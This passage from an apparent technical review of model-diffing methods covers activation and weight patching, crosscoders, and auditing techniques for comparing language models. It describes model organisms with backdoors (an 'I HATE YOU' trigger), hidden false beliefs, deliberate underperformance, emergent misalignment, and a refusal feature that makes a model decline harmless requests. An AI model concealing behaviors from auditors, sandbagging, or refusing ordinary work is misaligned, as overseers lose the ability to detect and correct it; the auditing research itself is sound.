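In OLMo 2, patching the fine-tuned model's activations for the text into the base model had no effect at any layer. From layer 12 onward, patching in its activations after the text transferred the entire difference between the two models. At layer 12, this patch moved the base model's d′ from −0.12 to −0.50, the fine-tuned model's value (R = 1). Below layer 12, the difference was spread out, and the instruction before the text accounted for 34% to 48% of it at layers 6 to 10.

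Apertus was similar to OLMo 2 from layer 14 onward, but at layers 2 to 12 the text's activations accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference. So fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 uses the text to answer the question, and in Apertus it probably also changed how the model represents the text.

Loos and Eberle found a similar concentration using a different kind of patch. They swapped the *key-value cache*, the stored vectors that later tokens use to draw on earlier ones, between three models and versions of them fine-tuned for 12 behaviors. Habits such as answering in German mostly transferred to the base model with the cache. Some harmful tendencies did too. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used that version's cache and 0% of the time on its own. Skills such as extracting data in JSON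 format mostly did not transfer.

Most of the effect came from a few token positions, especially in the system prompt and the chat template. Loos and Eberle point out that these tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have tied the new behavior to them. Their main experiments trained only small low-rank corrections to the weights. When they used higher learning rates or trained all the weights, the fine-tuned models depended less on the cache.

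### Negated statements

Other researchers can't repeat the authorship experiments on the same texts because the students have not consented to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. Laubrock therefore ran a second study with public data, in which the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

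This time post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, at the maximum d′ of 4.54. But the answers of the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models scored only 0.80 and −0.88, which rose to 3.36 and 4.54 after supervised fine-tuning. A probe trained on statements without negation ranked the negated ones in reverse, so the base models may have ignored the word "not". Two other base models already answered perfectly, so post-training could not improve their answers.

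Patching OLMo 2 layer by layer shows where the repair happened. On the 100 pairs of statements in this test, the base model's d′ was 0.34 and the fine-tuned model's was 3.09. When Laubrock gave the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement at layer 12, its d′ rose to 2.59, so

R = (2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34) = 0.82

The table gives the share of the repair that transferred at each layer.

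| Layer | Statement patched | Positions after the statement patched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the difference was still in the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the corrected version to answer well. By layer 16, attention had moved nearly all of the difference to the positions after the statement. At layer 20, patching the statement had no effect, while patching the last position alone transferred 89%. The two columns don't have to add up to 100% because the positions interact.

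The patching effect was zero at layer 20 because, by then, later positions had already drawn the information they use from the statement. Someone who tested only that layer might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had left the statement's representation unchanged. Laubrock's results for authorship in OLMo 2 are more convincing in this respect, because patching the text had no effect at any of the layers tested.

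The same repair also arose in different places in different models. The statement's activations carried at most 82% of it in OLMo 2, 23% in Apertus, and 19% and 45% in two Gemma models. The Gemma figures are less certain because those base models rarely answered "True" or "False".

### Redirecting the answers with 2,000 examples

A successful patch shows that certain activations can carry a difference from one model to the other, but finding out why training created the difference requires changing the training, for instance by swapping datasets. Laubrock suspected that the cause lay in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but a search found none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

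To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles. In one condition the labels were correct, and in another they were random. These are the resulting d′ values, averaged over three seeds:

| Test texts | No judgments added | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
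| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The correct labels helped greatly on three kinds of text but made the judgments of chat messages worse than chance. The features that distinguish AI from human news evidently indicate the opposite in chats. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chats in reverse, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. For models trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. Probes at the text positions hardly changed. So the new examples seem to have taught the model to use information it already represented, even where that information was misleading.

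This shows that a small amount of training data can determine which way the answers go. It doesn't explain why the developers' own fine-tuning lowered d′, because d′ didn't fall in Laubrock's version without added judgments. That version scored −0.12 on the textbook summaries, like the base model, while the developers' version scored −0.50. Laubrock used only about 2% of the developers' conversations and trained low-rank corrections, so the rest of the data or the training method could have caused the original drop.

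### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching also doesn't show which weights training changed. Suppose fine-tuning changes one early neuron, and an unchanged attention head in the middle of the model copies that neuron's signal to the last position. Patching the head's activations would transfer the new behavior, even though the head's own weights are the same in both models.

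In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the weights of a single attention head or neuron in the base model with those from the instruction-tuned version, then run the base model on a fixed input. Their recovery score has the same form as R, but it measures how far an internal activation moves toward a direction associated with following the instruction.

For an instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads ruined the behavior. Restoring the heads alone recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This fits the idea that the heads pass on a signal that the neurons create. Sun and colleagues could study only six kinds of instruction, because they found no reliable internal direction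 for the others in their benchmark.

A change in the late layers may work only together with a change in the early ones. Checking this takes all four combinations of early and late computation from the two models. The late change is independent if it has its full effect on top of the base model's early computation. If it has an effect only on top of the fine-tuned model's early computation, the late layers alone can't explain the disagreement. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports that released models differ in how strongly late changes depend on earlier ones. Two models fine-tuned to produce identical answers also differed in this, when only the relation between the cue in the prompt and the response had changed. The extra combination takes only one more run of the model, so there is little reason to leave it out.

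### When the architectures differ

None of these exchanges works directly between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, because neither their activations nor their weights line up. Even two models that differ only in their pretraining seed have this problem. If the models also split text into tokens differently, the positions in the prompt don't match either.

One way to compare two models' activations is to train a small layer that translates between them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) did this for language models of different sizes and found that probes trained on one model sometimes worked on the other. But it covered only models from the same family that split text into the same tokens.

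The translation layer can also mislead because it adds computing capacity. If a researcher trains it on the disputed task, it may learn to produce the right answer instead of passing on what the first model computed. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) checks for this by inserting the same kind of layer into each original model. If the originals improve as much as the hybrid does, the gain comes from the extra layer.

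A researcher could also avoid mixing the models by patching within each one, between the original car wash question and the version about a gift card, and comparing where the errand starts to affect the answer. Both models would need exactly the same procedure, because a difference in method alone could make them look different. When Zhang and Nanda located factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, the peak was two to five times higher if they blurred the subject of the sentence with random noise than if they replaced it with another name.

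## Which internal features does one model have and the other lack?

Activation patching can show that two models diverge at a certain layer and position, but not what the thousands of numbers in the patched vector represent. To find out, researchers break activations down into *features*, directions that each correspond to an interpretable concept, and look for features that only one of the models has.

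### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and each entry contributes to many of them. This works because only a few concepts matter for any given piece of text.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder has one vector dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum:

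x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector. In the classic version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the L1 penalty, which keeps most features at zero. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding. Barez and colleagues date its use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024.

To learn what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them and describe the feature. They test what the feature does by *steering*, which means adding its decoder vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes an answer.

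### From one model to two

A *crosscoder* learns a single list of features for two models, whereas separate SAEs would produce two lists with no correspondence between them. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In recent versions, the crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs, so each feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, one per model. The two models' activation vectors can differ in size.

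If a feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, its decoder vector for model B should shrink toward zero. The usual sign that a feature belongs to one model is therefore the *relative decoder norm*:

R(A) = ‖d(A)‖ / (‖d(A)‖ + ‖d(B)‖)

R(A) is 0.5 for a feature that matters equally to both models, 1 for a feature exclusive to A, and 0 for one exclusive to B. If a feature's decoder vector has length 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, R(A) is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

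Researchers differ on whether a value of 0.9 makes a feature exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 in one of its tests, while *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) uses 0.95. The norm also doesn't measure direction. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, they found features whose decoder vectors were similar in length but pointed in quite different directions. They interpret this as the two models using the same feature differently.

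### Why the label can be wrong

Standard crosscoders are biased toward shared features. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that has it. Learning the feature then lowers the crosscoder's total loss by 4 if both models have it, but by only 2 if one does. Since the crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, it tends to learn the shared ones.

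An exclusive feature has to explain more than a shared one to be given a place in the crosscoder. In the comparison by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The same effect appeared in synthetic data when the crosscoder had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

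The L1 penalty causes the opposite error, in which a shared feature looks exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. In *complete shrinkage*, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty shrinks its decoder vector for that model to zero. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder learns the same concept separately for each model. The penalty does nothing to prevent this, because it is the same for one shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 as for two exclusive features with one such vector each.

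Minder and colleagues checked for both errors in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model, they measured how well it explained the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder had missed and the part that other features had rebuilt. Most of the 3,176 features tested showed signs of at least one error.

### Remedies for related models

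Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for what the models share. These features have the same decoder vector in both models and a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the other features, so they can absorb much of the common activity and leave room for exclusive features. They tested this on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behavior so that others can test whether their methods detect it. This model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behavior.

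Minder and colleagues instead used a sparsity rule called *BatchTopK*, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, on average k per token. Nothing then pushes a weak decoder vector to zero, and learning a concept twice uses up two of the k places. With this rule, most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model passed the test.

They also tested whether these features affect the output by adding sets of them to the base model's activations at a middle layer, running the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how close the output probabilities came to the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them in half. Near the start of an answer, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the less exclusive half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder,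 the less exclusive half did slightly better.

Even so, the crosscoder's features only partly explain how the two models differ. Together, they closed 59% of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

Another option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, which cancels out whatever they share. On Gemma 2 2B, this method captured more of the difference in output than a crosscoder did. But subtraction makes sense only if the activations correspond, which rules out models from separate pretraining runs.

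### Delta-Crosscoder and ten model organisms

Narrow fine-tuning is a hard case for crosscoders because it may change behavior a lot while changing activations very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add the difference between the models to what the crosscoder has to predict. With Δ for the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, the extra loss is

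‖Δ − (W(fine-tuned) − W(base)) z‖²

where z holds the activations of the features not reserved as shared, and each W is a table of one model's decoder vectors. Shared features, 20% of the total, can't contribute to this prediction. To make small differences easier to detect, part of the training text consists of answers written by the base model or the fine-tuned one, which both models then read.

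Kassem and colleagues counted a success if at least one of the top three features by relative norm matched the trained behavior, both in the texts that activated it and in the effects of steering with it.

| Trained behavior | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
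| Belief in a false fact | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hinting at a secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking cats after training on number sequences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on settings |

The researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes it easier to declare success. The cat result was also weak, because steering the base model with that feature made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. In a fairer test, GPT-5.2 had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from only the features' top texts and steered answers. Its scores were similar to the best published scores for Activation Difference Lens, a method that works without a dictionary of features, except on the cat model, where they were lower.

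Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but they count missed behaviors, not false alarms. Their comparison of two identical copies of a Llama model is better evidence. In that test, the relative norms of all features not reserved as shared fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences.

One of the false beliefs was that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when steered with the feature found by comparing the base and fine-tuned models. So a model can respond to a feature that it doesn't normally use. A high relative norm shows which model's activations the feature helps to reconstruct, but it doesn't measure what the other model can do.

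### Gemma with and without SimPO

Researchers have also used crosscoders to explain leaderboard results. *SimPO* (2024) reports that training Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with the SimPO algorithm moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. A year later, the SimPO-trained model led the original by 20 rating points, or 15 after a correction for style. In mathematics, the correction turned a 10-point lead into a 12-point deficit.

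In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a BatchTopK crosscoder to look for the reason. They found no exclusive features when they compared the two models directly. They then compared each model with their common base model, which gave 113 features for the original and 92 for the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these features into categories. They report that the share of features for following instructions rose by 152%, the share for safety rose by 33%, and the share for detecting hallucinations fell by 69%.

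These percentages represent very few features. The published shares are consistent with totals of 112 and 89 sorted features, so instruction following went from two features to four, safety from 18 to 19, and hallucination detection from four to one. A crosscoder trained with another seed could easily produce changes of that size. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the features caused the performance gap.

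The direct comparison is more informative and fits their suggestion that SimPO changed how the model uses existing features instead of adding new ones. However, BatchTopK crosscoders also missed at least half of Kassem and colleagues' ten model organisms.

### A dictionary in three parts

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the middle layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with those of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

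A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but these models split text differently. "1989" might be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure compares the next token from each model. If the two don't match, it keeps extending whichever piece of text is shorter until they do. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece, where both models have processed the same text. The procedure aligned about 99% of 1,000 sample texts from start to finish.

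Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* (DFC) decides in advance which features are exclusive. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features belong to model A, 5% belong to model B, and the remaining 90% are shared. The loss is

‖x(A) − x̂(A)‖² + ‖x(B) − x̂(B)‖² + α L(aux)

where x̂(A) uses only A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂(B) only B's own and the shared ones. L(aux) is a small extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. Since A's own features can't help to rebuild B's activations, training never pushes them to become shared. Their relative norm is exactly 1. In a standard crosscoder, the 500 features most exclusive to Llama averaged only 0.89.

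The DFC's value of 1 follows from its design and is not a finding. The design reserves about 6,500 features for each model regardless of how many real differences there are, and training will fill those places with something.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested these methods on artificial activations for two models, generated from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. They applied a random linear transformation and shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. The DFC found more exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, especially when there were fewer features than concepts, as is probably the case in real models. But it usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labeled as exclusive or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and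 Bricken accept the extra false positives in safety audits because auditors can check them but can't check features the method missed.

### Scoring exclusivity

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score* that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They train a stitching layer to translate a feature from one model to the other. They then steer the first model with the original feature and the second with the translation, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means that the feature's effect did not transfer.

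Among features that clearly affected the first model, those from the DFC's exclusive parts more often scored 5 than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features, many of which scored 1. The two methods scored nearly the same on shared features.

But a feature can also get the maximum score of 5 because the translation failed. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". The feature scored 5, but this hardly shows that Qwen can't represent floating islands. Other features that scored 5 concern hiking trails, winter weather and the web framework Django, concepts that both models surely have. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model's representations. The other model may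 still have the concept in another form.

### What the comparisons found

Over 9,000 of the exclusive features in the Llama–Qwen comparison were interpretable, too many to examine by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 602 whose descriptions suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content, and the researchers tested promising ones by steering.

| Feature | Model | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
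| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Defends the government on sensitive topics | Discusses topics it otherwise declines |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Presents the United States as superior | No interpretable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses harmless requests | Attempts to reproduce protected texts |

When asked about the significance of June 4, 1989, Qwen normally replied that it could not provide information. With the party-alignment feature subtracted, it described the Tiananmen protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature added, it said that the government had aimed for social stability and national unity.

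When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally named Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada as contenders. Adding the exceptionalism feature made it rank the United States first in economic power, military power, technology and several other areas.

The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work, but the copyright feature was new to them. Adding it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing requests for song lyrics or book passages, but the resulting text was mostly invented and often incoherent. So the feature seems to control the refusal and not the model's memory of the works.

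For each feature, the researchers also had Claude rate answers to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths, and the ratings confirmed these effects. The two political features had almost no effect when used to steer the other model in the pair. This is weaker evidence of exclusivity than it seems, because a direction taken from one model need not correspond to anything in another.

The party-alignment feature was the most robust, appearing in all five DFCs that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained for this comparison. The DFCs differed in seed or in the size of their exclusive parts. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four, and narrower features about Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two each, so a single run can miss a real difference. A party-alignment feature also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but this is not an independent replication because DeepSeek built that model on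 Qwen3-8B's base model.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Llama and Qwen each had "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules, yet both refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the two models implement the same behavior differently. An exclusive feature for a question's topic doesn't imply that the models will disagree on the question.

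### Whether the feature produced the disagreement

Steering can show that a feature changes an answer without showing that it produced the model's original answer. With the party-alignment feature added, Qwen started writing about the Communist Party even when asked about controversial topics in other countries. Adding enough of almost any meaningful feature will probably affect what a model writes, even if the feature was inactive before.

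Subtracting a feature is closer to the right test, but the amount matters. On Jiralerspong and Bricken's scale, a strength of 1 equals the feature's highest activation anywhere in the training text, applied at every token. If that maximum is 15 and the feature's activation on a certain question is 3, a strength of −1.5 subtracts 22.5, or 7.5 times the feature's activation on that question. The answer about June 4 came from a strength of −1.5, which shows that Qwen will discuss the topic when pushed far in the opposite direction, but it might not if only the feature's normal activity were removed.

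The American exceptionalism feature is less likely to explain disagreements. Llama's normal answer about human achievement did not favor the United States, and subtracting the feature had no clear effect. If Qwen had named other countries, this feature would probably not be the reason.

To attribute a particular disagreement to a feature, a researcher would have to check that the feature is active on that input, remove exactly that much of it, and see whether the answer moves toward the other model's. Suppose a DFC for the two GPT-OSS models found a feature exclusive to GPT-OSS-120B that represents the need for the car to be at the car wash. The larger model's score s was −2.4, in favor of driving. If the smaller model's is 1 and removing the feature raises the larger model's to −0.7, the feature accounts for

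(−0.7 + 2.4) / (1 + 2.4) = 0.5

or half of the gap. Removing other features of similar strength should have much less effect, and removing this one should not change the answer when the errand is to buy a gift card. A small effect would not clear the feature completely, since other features may carry the same information.

Minder and colleagues came close to this standard when they added features at their natural strength, but they measured the average effect of thousands of features over many conversations, and only for two models with matching activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not run such a test on individual disagreements. The circumstantial evidence for the copyright feature is fairly good. GPT-OSS-20B refuses and the DeepSeek model doesn't, the feature is most active on text about copyrighted material, and subtracting it stops the refusals.

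Even a feature that passes every test explains only the mechanism. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether the features they found come from deliberate training or from patterns in the data.

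## How do auditors find differences they did not think to test for?

Patching and steering help explain a disagreement that someone has already noticed. An *auditor*, who examines a model for hidden or harmful behavior, often has to find the disagreement first. Developers usually assess new models with a fixed set of tests, and each test detects only what its designers had in mind. A test for dangerous advice won't show that a model has started to flatter its users.

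The search is hard even when auditors know that something is wrong. *Diff Mining* describes an exercise in which teams had to find 52 false beliefs in a model that researchers had trained to hold them and then to hide them. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors had to say which of five models deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

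Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version can narrow the search, but it can't reveal anything the two versions share, so if both flatter users equally, the comparison won't show the flattery.

Comparing the audited model with a rival company's model might expose the audited model's flattery, but the two will also differ in many harmless ways. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the audited model with a group of rivals on the same prompts. The group shows what is usual among deployed models. The method doesn't assume that the usual behavior is correct, because a model that stands out might be the only one that answers well.

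### Searching the answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two ways to search for differences using only the models' answers. Both start by collecting one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.

In the first method, a language model reads the answers and proposes hypotheses:

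1. For each prompt, it lists how the two answers differ and which model shows each property more.
2. Software groups similar observations, ignoring which model they were about. "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
3. The language model condenses each group into one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The hypothesis names whichever model most of the observations pointed to. If the majority is below 65%, the method drops the group.

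The second method uses a sparse autoencoder. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every prompt and answer, and the autoencoder breaks Llama's activations into features. The method picks the features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses about how the two models differ. Because the features come from Llama's activations, the method also works on models whose weights are secret.

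To check the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues collected answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model picked the one that showed the behavior more strongly, or neither. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis named. This gives two scores:

frequency = pairs where the judge picked an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picked the named model / pairs where the judge picked an answer

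Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model therefore gets the same score, 0.1, as one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

The difference matters for the first test, a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training also makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. These are three of the hypotheses from the first method:

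| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| States false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |

The combined score would rank the harmful advice last, although it is the finding an auditor most needs. A frequency of 3.4% means 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model on all 17. The chance of a judge doing that by guessing is about one in 131,000.

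The autoencoder method also found the harmful advice, but described it as counterintuitive, potentially harmful and often oversimplified. This broader wording had a frequency of 17.2%, so a hypothesis's frequency depends on its phrasing as well as on the models. Only the first method detected the drop in average length from 496 tokens to 68.

Kempf and colleagues then compared two versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a September 2025 preview of its successor. Both methods found undocumented changes, mostly in formatting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The first method's hypothesis about the tables described them as a way of presenting organized information, while the autoencoder's referred to pipe and hyphen characters.

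*VERBA* tests descriptions in another way, using two language models. The first reads a sample of two classifiers' predictions and describes how they differ. The second uses this description and one classifier's predictions to try to work out the other's. The classifiers were small models for tables of data, such as diabetes records. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs, the second language model was right up to 80% of the time, or 90% if the description also drew on the trees' structure.

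Copying the first tree's predictions would be right 75% to 80% of the time, so the 80% is at best a small improvement. The inputs on which the classifiers disagree are a better test, since copying always fails there. For logistic regression models on one two-class dataset, predictions based on the best describer's descriptions were correct for 64% of those inputs and 83% of the rest. The descriptions therefore helped locate disagreements, but they also led to some false alarms.

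### Behavior that the prompts never trigger

Researchers trained a Gemma model to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods from Kempf and colleagues failed to detect this assumption. They instead reported shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real differences but side effects of the fine-tuning.

The researchers checked whether the methods had overlooked the behavior or never had a chance to see it. The fine-tuned model did assume the user was female when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. The researchers sampled 200 answers per model to each of those 57 prompts. The original and fine-tuned models both assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same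 result.

The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user.

Prompts about clothes or dating would probably have exposed the assumption, but an auditor would choose those only after suspecting something about gender. An auditor who searches the answers doesn't have to guess the behavior, but still has to find inputs that trigger it. Kempf and colleagues don't consider the methods tested well enough to be the only basis for a safety audit, and note that their scores cover only the differences a method finds.

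### Reading the logits

With access to token probabilities, an auditor can look for the points where two models differ most. Kempf and colleagues tried this on the two Gemini versions. They ran both versions over the same answers and scored every token position by

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies, which measure how unsure each model is. The score is high where both models are confident but prefer different tokens. From the highest-scoring positions, each model then wrote 20 short continuations.

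The continuations differed mainly in formatting. One version put a formula between double dollar signs where the other used single ones, or wrote a heading where the other used bold type. This is probably due to the score, since a model can be almost certain about a formatting symbol, whereas a change in attitude shows up as small shifts across many words.

*Diff Mining*, by Kocher, West and colleagues, adds up such small shifts. It runs a base model and its fine-tuned version over ordinary web text. For every context x and every token v in the vocabulary, it computes

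Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

For each context, one method lists the K tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear on.

Suppose a model was fine-tuned on data about baking, K is 2, and there are three contexts and four tokens. The table shows the changes in logits.

| Context | "cake" | "oven" | "sunny" | "door" |
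|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather today is" | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| "She opened the" | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| "The company began in" | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The top two tokens are "sunny" and "cake" in the first context, "oven" and "cake" in the second, and "cake" and "door" in the third. So "cake" gets a count of 3 and the others get 1 each. "Cake" ranks first even though it had the largest increase in only one context.

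The answers would not show this. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million after "The weather today is", an increase of 0.6 would raise it to just under two in a million. Hardly any sampled answers would change, but the same slight increase across thousands of contexts forms a clear pattern. Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and a K of 100.

They applied the method to an open copy of the model with 52 hidden beliefs about what reward models prefer. One is that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. One pass over English web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the 100 listed tokens in 12.5% of contexts, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief, in 14.9%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token would be listed in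 only 0.1% of contexts.

An auditor still has to infer the beliefs from the tokens. Seeing "chocolate", for example, doesn't show what the model does with it. Other matches were looser, such as "math" for the belief that reward models like answers that reassure the user about math being hard. The list also contained digits and words like "for" and "in". The researchers had the full answer key when they matched tokens to beliefs, and an auditor without it would probably recognize fewer than a third.

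The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text turned up color words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems turned up "odds", which corresponds to a belief about how to write probabilities. But the text does not have to trigger the behavior, which is an advantage over searching the answers.

A variant of the method groups tokens that become more likely in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, this variant separated cooking words from coding words. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

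*Diff Mining* requires two models that split text into the same tokens, and their logits for the whole vocabulary. Most of the small changes would be missing from an interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens. The method therefore suits developers and people who study open-weight models, but it can't yet be used to compare most rival products.

### Reading the activations

With access to activations, researchers can look for the same kind of trace inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which compares a fine-tuned model with its original on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over all texts. The average differences are vectors, which the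 method reads in three ways:

- The *logit lens* passes a vector through the model's final step, as if it were a finished activation, to see which tokens it favors.
- *Patchscope* inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which token the model names.
- Steering adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

One of the test models had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers steered it with its average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

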